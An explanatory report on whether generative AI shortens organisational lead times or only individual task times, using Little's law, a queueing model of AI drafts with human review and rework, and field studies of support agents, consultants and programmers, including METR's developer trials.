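# Does generative AI speed up organisations or only individual tasks? Task time, queues and end-to-end delivery

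## Task time, throughput and lead time

Many studies measure how much faster people work when they use generative AI to answer customers, write programs, summarise files or prepare letters. Most of these studies measure single tasks. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) point out in *Queue & AI* that the usual measures are the number of tasks a worker completes per hour and the average time a worker spends on one case.

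Someone who has filed an insurance claim or asked for a software fix cares more about when the answer comes than how many minutes a worker spent on it. The organisation also wants to know how many answers it gets out in a month. The question is whether, when generative AI shortens individual tasks, the organisation delivers more and the people waiting get their results sooner.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that developers with AI tools raised their coding activity by as much as 180% but released only about 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Economists call the share of a gain at one stage that appears at a later stage its *pass-through*, which here was about a sixth.

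### The claims office

For example, an insurance office that settles small household claims might receive eight new claims on an average working day and have about forty open at any time. A handler spends an hour on each claim, reading the file, checking the policy, writing to the claimant and proposing a sum.

That hour is the *task time*, the human working time on one claim. It includes the time to check anything an AI system drafted and, where the office records it, the time to correct mistakes later. *Waiting time*, which makes up most of the claim's stay, is the time it spends in a handler's tray or in a folder of files that lack a plumber's report. *Lead time* runs from the claim's arrival to its completion, including waiting time. An office with short waits and short lead times has good *responsiveness*. *Throughput* is the number of claims the office finishes in a day or a month.

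*Utilisation* is the share of available working time that the work takes up. If the handlers have ten hours a day between them for claims, and eight claims a day take eight hours, their utilisation is 80%. The *bottleneck* is the stage whose capacity limits the output of the whole office. If the handlers could finish ten claims a day but the supervisor has time to sign only eight, the office closes eight a day, however fast the handlers are.

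Waiting can make up nearly all of the lead time. In *Reengineering Work*, Hammer (1990) repeats one insurer's estimate that an application spent 22 days in process and received 17 minutes of work, which is less than 0.2% of the time if a day is eight hours. Hammer was a consultant who sold the redesign of such processes, so the exact figure is unreliable. He gives more detail about the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, where an application passed through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people. This typically took five to 25 days, most of them spent passing information between departments. The company then gave each application to one case manager, supported by an expert system (an earlier kind of AI). The computers helped mainly by letting one person do what 19 had done in sequence. Turnaround fell to between two and five days, and case managers could handle more than twice the earlier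 volume of applications.

Property insurance claims still spend weeks in stages where no claims handler is working, such as repairs, so a faster letter from the insurer does little for a homeowner waiting for a roofer. JD Power's *Homeowners Insurance Claims Satisfaction Improves as Repair Cycle Times Improve* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,093 American homeowners who had filed a property claim. They waited 40.7 days on average for the final payment, and the repair alone took 29.6 days. Both times were about three days shorter than a year earlier. JD Power credits insurers' digital tools for part of the improvement, but it also mentions a calm hurricane season and fewer claims.

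### Little's law

One equation ties these quantities together. John Little, an operations researcher, published a general proof in 1961. For the claims office it reads:

average open claims = claims arriving per day × average lead time

With 40 open claims and eight arrivals a day, the average lead time is five working days, or 40 working hours, and the handler works on the claim for one of those hours.

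Textbooks write Little's law as L = λW, where L is the number of items in the system, λ (lambda) the arrival rate and W the average wait. In *Little's Law*, Little and Graves (2008) use W for an item's whole time in the system, including service, so their "wait" is what this report calls lead time.

The proof is close to bookkeeping. Suppose a clerk counts the open claims every day for 20 working days, and the counts add up to 800 claim-days. Dividing 800 by the 20 days gives an average of 40 open claims. If 160 claims arrived over the same period, dividing 800 by 160 gives an average of 5 working days in the office per claim. Both averages come from the same total because, as Little (2011) put it in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, "An item in queue is also waiting."

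The law therefore holds regardless of how many handlers there are, what order they work in or how uneven the claims are. It also lets us calculate average response time without timing individual messages. For example, a student who gets 50 e-mails a day that need a reply, and has 150 unanswered on average, takes an average of three days to reply.

Little's law requires that everything that arrives eventually leaves, and that over the period the number of items waiting stays roughly constant and the items do not get older overall. Little and Graves illustrate the last condition with a shop that always stocks 100 dolls and sells two a week, which suggests that a doll stays 50 weeks. But customers avoid the dolls with mauve hats, so those accumulate while the others sell faster and faster, and the 50-week figure is accurate for neither kind. The same can happen in a claims office that clears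 the easy files and leaves the hard ones.

The equation does not include handling time. A shorter task can change the lead time only by changing how many claims are open or how many come in. Whether it does depends on what the claims are waiting for, which the law does not cover.

### What fifteen minutes are worth

Suppose an AI system drafts the letters and summarises the files, and handling falls from 60 minutes to 45.

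In the office whose handlers have ten hours a day for eight hours of work, the forty open claims are waiting for a document from a doctor, a garage or a plumber, not for a handler. The documents take as long to arrive as before, so the five-day lead time falls by 15 minutes. By Little's law, the average number of open claims falls from 40 to 39.75.

A weekly approval meeting gives the same average gain, but spreads it unevenly. A claim that is ready at 2.45 on Tuesday instead of 3.00 still waits for Friday's meeting. Only a claim that would have missed the meeting by less than 15 minutes now catches it, and that claim gains a week. A forty-hour week has 160 quarter-hours, so if claims become ready at random times, roughly one in 160 gains a week and the rest gain nothing.

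The handlers save two hours a day between them, which is worth money to the insurer. If it uses that time to take on a neighbouring branch's claims, so that ten arrive each day instead of eight, throughput rises by a quarter. Ten claims would have filled all the handlers' working hours before AI, but now take seven and a half hours. The documents take as long as before, though, so each claim still takes five days and about fifty are open.

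In a second version of the office, every file is complete, the handlers have only eight hours a day in total, and the forty open claims are left over from a stormy fortnight. Eight hours of work arrive each day, so the handlers keep pace but never clear the backlog. When each claim takes 45 minutes instead of an hour, they can finish ten and two-thirds a day. The backlog then shrinks by two and two-thirds claims a day and is gone after fifteen working days. From then on, a claim that arrives in the morning normally leaves the same day. The claimant gains more than four days from a 15-minute saving because the handlers also saved 15 minutes on every claim ahead of it in the queue. Throughput rises for three weeks and then returns to eight claims a day, because only eight arrive.

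| Situation | Claims per handling hour | Throughput per day | Open claims | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 8 | 40 | 5 days |
| With AI, claims wait for outside documents | 1.33 | 8 | 39.75 | 5 days less 15 minutes |
| The same, with a neighbouring branch's claims added | 1.33 | 10 | about 50 | about 5 days |
| With AI, claims had waited for handlers, old pile cleared | 1.33 | 8 | fewer than 8 | under a day |

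Tasks per hour rises by a third in every row with AI. This figure is accurate, but it covers only the time a handler spends working on a claim, which is the smallest part of the claimant's wait. The same rise can therefore appear in an office that has become much more responsive and in one whose claimants will never notice the change.

The last row is a simplification. Real claims arrive in bunches and some take three hours, so a queue always remains. Waits rise steeply as utilisation approaches 100%, and at 100% the backlog would grow without limit. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can lengthen the average wait while shortening the average task, if it makes task times uneven enough.

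Hospitals are familiar with the steep part of this curve. Little recounts the staffing rules of Mark Harris, a physician at TeamHealth, a company that runs emergency departments. If ten patients arrive each hour and a doctor can treat two and a half, the department needs at least four doctors. Harris advises having 10 to 20% more than the minimum, accepting that some will be idle at times. Extra doctors do not help a department that is short of nurses, because patients queue for the nurses and the added doctors have nothing to do.

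An AI tool that speeds up one group of workers is like those extra doctors. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) makes this point using Eliyahu Goldratt's Theory of Constraints, a management theory which holds that speeding up one step does not raise total output if the bottleneck is elsewhere. In *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation of software teams, AI-written code shortened lead times for a team whose reviewers had time to spare. The same volume of code overwhelmed the reviewers of a weaker team, whose lead times grew to at least five times their starting level.

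### A real claims office

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) decides which veterans receive compensation for illness or injury from military service. It completed a record 3 million claims in fiscal year 2025, according to congressional testimony by Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, reported in GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. The average claim took 141 days in January 2025 and 81 days by the time of the hearing, according to GovExec (2026). By the end of May 2026 the average was 78.6 days, according to a VA announcement carried by the American Legion (2026). Throughput rose and lead time fell together, as they do when an office works through a backlog.

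Devlin reported 1,418,000 completed disability claims between the start of the fiscal year in October and 22 March, or about 8,200 a day. With each claim taking 81 days, Little's law implies about 660,000 open claims, though the estimate is rough because that number was falling. The VA's own "backlog" was below 90,000 because it counts only claims that have waited more than 125 days.

AI and older automation contributed to this by helping to gather evidence. The VA's systems fetch medical records once a veteran signs a release, and people make the decisions. In *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, a statement to Congress for the Veterans of Foreign Wars, a group that helps veterans file claims, Gallucci attributes the delay almost entirely to gathering evidence and arranging medical examinations. Staff can rate a complete file in days, so a tool that only helped them write decisions faster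 would have done little to shorten the wait.

These figures do not show how much of the improvement is due to AI. Gallucci also lists new hiring, mandatory overtime and years of digitisation, and the average was already falling from 152 days at the 2024 peak of the backlog.

The VA's average time runs only to its decision, but a veteran who disputes that decision may ask for a second look, called a higher-level review. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that the number of pending reviews has doubled since January 2025. In one of Katz's cases, Paul Rushing received a denial that mentioned medical problems he did not have. Errors that slip past the first check create *rework*, which adds to the load of the system that made them.

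Record numbers of decisions would lead to more reviews even if the error rate stayed the same, but would be unlikely to double them. Devlin put accuracy at 93.95%, the highest in two years. Democrats on the committee disputed that errors had not risen, and Gallucci wrote that quality had lagged as processing sped up. For a veteran who wins only on review, the 78.6 days covers the wait for the initial, wrong decision but not the time spent on the review.

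## How much faster single tasks get, and for whom

The claims office example uses an invented figure, a saving of a quarter of the handlers' time on each claim. Measured effects range from much larger savings to slowdowns. In one early experiment, programmers with an AI tool finished an exercise in less than half the usual time. In a later one, experienced programmers with better AI tools took almost a fifth longer than without them.

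Some researchers report the change in time per task, and others report the change in tasks per hour. In the claims office, 25% less time per claim meant 33% more claims an hour. The gap between the two figures widens as the effect grows: 13% less time means 15% more output an hour, while 55% less time means 122% more.

### Support agents in a chat window

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software to small firms in the United States. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions by chat. Chats averaged 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time diagnosing the problem. The company assigned chats at random, so good agents did not get easier customers.

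The AI tool ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model now many generations old. It suggested replies during the chat, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Because the company gave agents access at different times, the economists could compare the change among agents who had the tool with the change among those who did not yet have it, a method called *difference-in-differences*.

Agents with the tool resolved 15% more customer issues per hour. (The first draft, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues released in 2023, had 14%, and both numbers still circulate.) Three things changed at once: each chat took less time, agents handled more chats at the same time, and a slightly larger share of chats ended with the problem solved. The three combine like this:

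issues resolved per hour = (chats open at once ÷ hours per chat) × share resolved

In a made-up example, an agent keeps two chats open, each lasts 40 minutes, and 80% end in a solution, so the agent solves 2.4 issues an hour. If the agent instead keeps 2.1 chats open on average, finishes each in 37 minutes and solves 81%, the rate rises to about 2.76, which is the 15% gain. Each customer's chat is only three minutes shorter, so little of the gain may reach any one customer. An agent could even raise the hourly figure by opening more chats while each customer waited longer between replies.

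The effect varied widely between agents. The less skilled and less experienced resolved 30% more issues an hour, and agents with two months' experience who used the tool performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change among the most skilled and experienced agents, who became slightly faster but whose conversations fell slightly in quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found a similar pattern, with response times falling among the bottom fifth of agents and rising among the top fifth.

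When agents had the tool, customers were more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit. A support centre can benefit in these ways even if its agents don't answer faster.

### Writers and consultants

Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing assignments from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate e-mail, and let a random half use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users took 40% less time than the others, and graders scored their texts 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most.

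*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first circulated in 2023, reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, where three of the co-authors also worked. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, consultants with access to it finished 12% more tasks, took 25% less time and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%.

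The researchers also picked one task, a business case, that looked similar but that GPT-4 did badly. Consultants who used the model on it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. The "jagged frontier" of the title refers to this pattern, in which the model can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person.

The set of tasks beyond the frontier has changed a great deal since GPT-4, so the business case itself is out of date. The problem it exposed still matters for an organisation with several stages of work, because a wrong recommendation that takes an hour less to write counts as a gain in task time until a colleague or client finds the mistake.

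### Programmers with GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot began as a tool that suggests the next lines of code while a programmer types. GitHub's own researchers asked 95 developers to write a simple web server, a two-hour exercise, and those with Copilot finished in about 55% less time. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), this became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers. The exercise suited the tool unusually well because developers have published many such servers, so the model's training data probably included similar code.

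Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot to a random group of its developers before the rest. The companies designed and ran the experiments, and the researchers analysed the data afterwards. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The researchers counted tasks mainly as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that developers submit for review before the changes join the main code.

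The standard error on that 26% is 10.3 percentage points, so the true average effect could plausibly lie between about 6% and 46%. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* adds that results varied between companies. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers took up the tool more often and gained more from it.

If developers worked the same hours on tasks of the same size, completing 26% more tasks means spending about 21% less time on each, compared with 55% less in the exercise. *Vibe Coding* describes the 26% result as roughly half the earlier 55%, but that compares an increase in tasks completed with a reduction in time per task. A somewhat smaller effect was to be expected, since the exercise consisted entirely of coding and a working week does not.

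Counting pull requests can also mislead, because a developer who splits one change into two submits twice as many for the same work. If an AI tool encourages smaller changes or wordier code, output measures rise without any gain in productivity. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, raised this objection and designed a trial to avoid the problem.

### METR's trial of 2025

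In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they already contributed to. Most were bug fixes and new features, and they took two hours on average. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were defined before the toss, nobody could create an apparent gain by splitting them into smaller pieces.

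The developers knew their projects very well, having worked on them for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. On jobs randomly assigned to allow AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now long out of date.

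Jobs with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder jobs in the AI group, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed the cut had been 20%. Experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which jobs would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and real times, but they misjudged AI's effect on those times.

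To see where developers' time went, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reading it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the AI's code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

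The developers were free to leave the AI off, so poor suggestions alone cannot explain why they were slower. They must have used it on tasks where it slowed them down, either because they overrated it or because they preferred it for other reasons. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among the five factors that probably contributed, but leave open whether developers traded speed for ease. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and most kept using Cursor after the trial.

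Less effort may also explain why they felt faster, though the trial did not test this. Another possible reason is that jobs with AI allowed produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they were forecast to take. A developer or manager who judged the work by the amount of code would have seen progress, even though the jobs were taking longer.

The trial had only sixteen participants, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where they would expect AI to help more. The trial does show that skilled people can use a tool for months and be wrong about whether it speeds up or slows down their own work.

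### What the February 2026 follow-up can show

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run programs on their own from written instructions. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The design was the same as in the first trial, but the pay changed to $50 an hour. METR (2026) published the estimates in February with a warning that they were unreliable.

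| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that presented METR's results as new research showing an 18% productivity boost. That estimate comes from ten people. The larger group's estimate was 4%, and the uncertainty intervals for both estimates include zero.

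METR's main concern is that its study missed some developers and tasks. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. If AI helps most with the held-back tasks, the measured saving is too small, and METR considers its estimates a probable lower bound.

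That argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and developers in the first trial got this wrong. They are more likely to be right about a job that shrinks from 20 hours to two than about one that shrinks by a fifth. So METR's reading is likely correct, but the follow-up data cannot confirm it. METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any increase in speed since early 2025, and it bases its belief that developers are now faster largely on conversations with them.

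There were two further problems with measuring time. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when a coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. Others did not know how much time to record because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. If a developer spends five minutes writing an instruction and ten checking the result, and the agent runs for 45 minutes in between, the task time is 15 minutes but the change is ready after an hour. With chatbots and tools that complete lines of code, the two times had been nearly the same.

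### Estimates for coding agents in 2026

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that economists had mostly measured first-generation tools (code completion and chat) and had not distinguished agents from them. METR's first trial is a partial exception, since developers used Cursor's agent or chat functions on most of the tasks where AI was allowed. Still, most of the widely quoted numbers come from tools that few programmers would now choose.

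The largest field estimate for agents comes from Microsoft. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of its engineers between January and April 2026, when the company offered them Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted either agent merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted through the four months.

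This is close to the 26% from the Copilot experiments, but Microsoft's engineers had already had access to Copilot in their editors for several years, so the 24% is on top of any gains from those tools. It is also weaker evidence than an experimental result, because engineers chose whether to use the agents. Those who were already submitting two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI and were also more likely to keep using it. The researchers work for a company that sells one of the two products. They acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

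AI companies report far larger numbers. Anthropic said its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this could imply for research output, assuming that a line of code is as valuable as before. Because coding is only part of a researcher's job, the estimated increase was much smaller than eightfold, but research output more than doubled in every model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. It depends heavily on the assumption about lines of code, and in METR's own 2025 trial, AI produced more lines for the same work.

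Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured output in estimated hours of work instead of lines of code. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer working without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository. On a small but growing share of contributors' working days, the estimate for one person's changes exceeded 24 hours. This supports the claim that some engineers now deliver more in a day than anyone could by hand. The analysis doesn't estimate an average speed-up, and its results depend on how well the AI models judge human working time.

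Surveys report the largest speedups. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. But without AI the researcher would never have built it, and the project may hardly need it. Adding up the hours that all of today's tasks would have taken by hand therefore overstates the gain from AI.

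The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed replied, and its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

### Why novices gain and experts sometimes lose

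Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the support tool passed the habits of the best agents on to everyone else. A language model picks up patterns from thousands of recorded chats, including things good agents do but can't explain. Consistent with this, weaker agents began to write more like strong ones. Agents had also evidently learned from the tool, because during software outages, when the suggestions stopped, those who had used it still did better than they had before it arrived. Those who had followed its advice most closely did best. The best agents had little to learn from the tool because it copied what they already did.

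Heavier use of the tool does not seem to fully explain why novices gain more. Cui and colleagues did find higher adoption among less experienced developers, and support agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more. But the top support agents also followed the suggestions more over time, yet they did not gain as novices did, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

The details of the support study suggest that seniority may be a proxy for how much an agent already knows about a particular problem compared with what the model can provide. Gains were largest on moderately rare problems. Agents already knew how to handle the common ones, and the model had been trained on too few examples of the rarest ones to help much.

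That would also fit the METR trial, where AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew better. Much of what they knew about their projects was unwritten, so the AI had no access to it. In the consulting case, too, GPT-4 may have lacked what the task needed, and the consultants who trusted it did worse than those who relied on themselves.

Inexperience with AI is another possible explanation for why METR's developers slowed down, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody improved noticeably over the first 30 to 50 hours with it. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey who had more experience with AI tools did report larger gains, but people who benefit from a tool also tend to keep using it.

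Ten developers from METR's first trial returned for its second experiment. They knew their projects at least as well as before, yet they were an estimated 18% faster with AI, whereas the 16 developers in the first trial had together been 19% slower. If that difference reflects better tools, AI does not have to slow down people who know their work well, and the models of early 2025 were simply not good enough to help them. Agents may even help experts more than others, because a person who hands over a whole change has to judge the result, but the Microsoft and METR studies are not enough to establish this.

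### What the studies timed

These studies measured working time, output or opinion. None measured waiting time or lead time, so their figures leave out at least part of any time the work spent waiting for someone.

| Study | Measure | Time left out |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Issues resolved per hour, length of chat | Customer's wait for an agent |
| Noy and Zhang | Minutes per text | None arose: people worked alone on set assignments |
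| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Tasks finished, time, quality | None arose, for the same reason |
| Cui and colleagues | Pull requests completed | Wait before work starts and during review |
| Becker and colleagues, and METR's follow-up | Working time that developers reported | Wait for a reviewer |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Pull requests merged | Wait before work starts and during review |
| METR's 2026 survey | Workers' own estimates | All waiting |

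Becker and colleagues came nearest to measuring end-to-end delivery time. They recorded developers' work on a change before and after a colleague reviewed it, so their figure includes corrections the reviewer asked for but not the hours or days the finished change waited for review.

Merged pull requests measure throughput. They count changes that have passed review and joined the main code, so Microsoft's 24% increase includes the effect of any delay or help from reviewers. The wait for each change could still have been shorter, unchanged or longer. By Little's law, the average wait also depends on how many unfinished changes were open, which the researchers did not report.

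## How faster tasks can shorten or lengthen a queue

The field studies timed people at work but did not measure how long tasks waited. For a simple queue, the average wait can be calculated from how much work arrives, how long it takes people on average, and how uneven those times are. In May 2026, Bartolucci and Vivo did this for AI-assisted work and derived exact conditions under which a tool that shortens the average task also lengthens the queue. Their result is theoretical, with illustrative numbers, and they did not test it on workplace records, but an organisation could check the conditions against its own data.

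### Drafts, reviews and rework

In the model, tasks such as insurance claims, support cases or code changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per hour. A single team deals with them one at a time, in order of arrival. The team either does a task by hand or lets AI write a first draft, which takes almost no human time. A person then reviews the draft for r hours.

Review misses some errors. The chance that an error gets past the reviewer falls as r rises, quickly at first and then more slowly, because the first minutes catch the obvious mistakes. Some errors may survive any amount of checking. An error that gets through comes back later as a complaint, a correction or an audit, and takes the same team another R hours. If p is the chance of that happening, the average human time on an AI-assisted task is

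r + p × (average R)

Bartolucci and Vivo put this into a formula that Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchine worked out in the early 1930s:

W = λE[T²] / (2C(C − λE[T]))

W is the average wait before anyone starts on a task. T is the hours of human time one task takes, including rework. E[T] is the average of T, and E[T²] is the average of the squared times. C is the team's capacity, measured in hours of attention per clock hour, so C is 1 for one person working alone. λE[T] is the hours of work arriving per hour, and dividing it by C gives the utilisation. As utilisation approaches 100%, the bracket in the denominator approaches zero, so waits rise steeply.

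### Why uneven tasks make everyone wait

The squared term in the formula is surprising, but a small example explains it. In a claims office with one handler, a new claim has to wait while the handler finishes the current claim and works through those already in the tray.

By Little's law, the tray holds λW claims on average. Each takes an average of E[T] hours, so clearing the tray takes λW × E[T] hours.

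How long a new claim waits for the current one to finish depends on how much claims vary in length. If every claim takes exactly 60 minutes, a new claim that finds the handler busy arrives, on average, halfway through the current one and waits 30 minutes for it to end. If half the claims take 10 minutes and half take 110, the average is still 60, but the handler spends 110 of every 120 working minutes on long claims. A new claim that finds the handler busy therefore almost always arrives during a long one, and the average wait for the current claim to end rises to about 51 minutes.

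In general that remaining time is E[T²] / (2E[T]). The handler is busy for a share λE[T] of the day, so on average a newcomer waits λE[T²]/2 for the desk to clear. Adding the two parts gives

W = λE[T²]/2 + λE[T] × W

and solving for W gives the formula above, with C equal to 1.

Statisticians measure unevenness with the *squared coefficient of variation*, written c², which is the variance divided by the square of the average. It is 0 when every task takes the same time and about 0.7 in the office with 10-minute and 110-minute claims. With it, and with ρ (rho) for utilisation, the formula splits into three factors for a one-person team:

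W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × E[T]

An AI tool that cuts the average task time lowers the first and last factors. If some AI-assisted tasks come back for long repairs, the middle factor rises, and the wait can get shorter or longer.

### A 15% saving, calculated through

Bartolucci and Vivo assume that manual tasks take an average of one hour with a c² of 0.10, or a standard deviation of about 19 minutes. With AI, every draft gets a half-hour review, and 15% of tasks come back with an error. The average AI-assisted task takes 0.85 hours, or 51 minutes.

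For tasks to average 51 minutes, a returning error must take about 2 hours 20 minutes to fix. So 85% of tasks take half an hour, and the other 15% take 2 hours 50 minutes on average and use half of the team's working time. This variation in task time raises c² to 1.25, more than twelve times the manual figure.

The table gives the results in hours for one reviewer. Because a manual task takes one hour, λ is also the utilisation of the manual system. The waits come from Bartolucci and Vivo's formula. We calculated the lead times ourselves by adding the average handling time to the wait.

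| Tasks per hour (λ) | Wait, manual | Wait, with AI | Lead time, manual | Lead time, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 1.85 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 2.03 | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| 0.9 | 4.95 | 3.11 | 5.95 | 3.96 |

When the manual team is busy half the time, AI saves nine minutes per task but lengthens the average wait by about nine minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo call this effect the *variance wedge*. At 90% utilisation, the same tool cuts the wait by almost two hours. The average wait is the same with or without AI at an arrival rate of about λ = 0.76.

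The three factors account for the reversal. AI roughly doubles the middle one, from 0.55 to 1.125, however busy the team is. At half load, the first factor falls only from 1 to 0.74, too little to offset that increase. At λ = 0.9, it falls from 9 to about 3.3, because AI cuts utilisation from 90% to 76.5%, away from the steep end of the curve. The wait therefore drops by 37%, far more than the 15% saved on each task.

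The general condition for AI to shorten the wait is

(1 + c² with AI) / (1 + c² manual) < (manual time / AI time)² × (1 − ρ with AI) / (1 − ρ manual)

Bartolucci and Vivo call the right-hand side a "variance budget", meaning the extra unevenness a queue can absorb. With their manual figures, c² with AI could be at most 0.75 at half load, and the assumed 1.25 exceeds that limit. At λ = 0.9 the limit is nearly 2.6.

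By our calculation, however, total lead time is longer with AI only between about λ = 0.48 and λ = 0.67, and by about 1% at most. Outside that range, the minutes saved in handling outweigh any extra wait, and beyond λ = 0.76 the wait itself is shorter. With these numbers, the variance wedge takes away the benefit of faster tasks for some values of λ but hardly ever leaves the average customer worse off.

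At half load, an office that tracks only average lead time would report no change, but the effect differs between customers. The 85% whose drafts are correct wait 0.71 hours and then another half hour for review. Their total of 1.21 hours is about a fifth less than the 1.55 hours they would wait if the work were done by hand. The other 15% wait more than three and a half hours for a correct result.

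Using AI on half of the tasks does not avoid the problem in this model, because each additional task that goes through AI pushes the average wait in the same direction. The best share is therefore either none or all. This result assumes that the tasks are identical. An office that can recognise which claims AI handles well should send it those and handle the rest without it, and Bartolucci and Vivo agree that partial use makes sense once tasks differ.

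### Reviewers check less when the queue is long

The half-hour review is also a simplification. A real reviewer glances at a draft, notices a vague citation or a missing calculation, judges how likely the draft is to be wrong, and decides how long to spend on it. Bartolucci and Vivo ask what the best rule for making that decision would be.

Let π be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the draft contains an error, K the cost of an error that gets through, and κ (kappa) the reviewer's skill, meaning how fast checking removes risk. The remaining quantity is θ (theta), the cost of an hour of review. This is more than the reviewer's wage, since an hour on one draft delays every task behind it, and the delay costs more when the queue is long. The reviewer should open a draft only if π is above

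π* = θ / (κK)

and should keep checking until the remaining risk has fallen to π*. Costlier errors and more skilful reviewers lower the threshold, and a longer queue raises it.

In their example, two teams receive the same number of tasks per hour, but the second gets risky drafts more often. Its queue is therefore longer, with an average wait of 1.76 hours compared with 0.75 in the first team. The longer queue raises the threshold for reviewing a draft from about an 11% chance of error in the first team to 33% in the second. Under the formula, a draft with a 50% chance of being wrong gets 46 minutes of review in the first team and 13 in the second. A draft with a 20% chance of being wrong gets 19 minutes in the first team and none in the second.

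Each reviewer in this example does what is best for the whole queue, given its length. But the team with the more dangerous drafts checks each one less, and the errors it lets through return as work for the same people. Bartolucci and Vivo note that their equations can have more than one solution, so the same team with the same tasks could settle into either a calm state or a congested one with little checking. They report the calmest solution.

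Before generative AI, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) had reached a similar rule in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, which models someone who runs imperfect tests on each customer while others wait. Under some further conditions, the range of beliefs about a customer that make another test worthwhile should narrow as the queue grows.

*Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested such a model in the laboratory and found that participants responded too little to the queue. They stopped testing too early when few people were waiting and too late when many were, so they ended up with both lower accuracy and higher congestion costs than necessary. If reviewers of AI drafts behave the same way, they will cut back their checking too little when the queue is long, and customers will wait longer.

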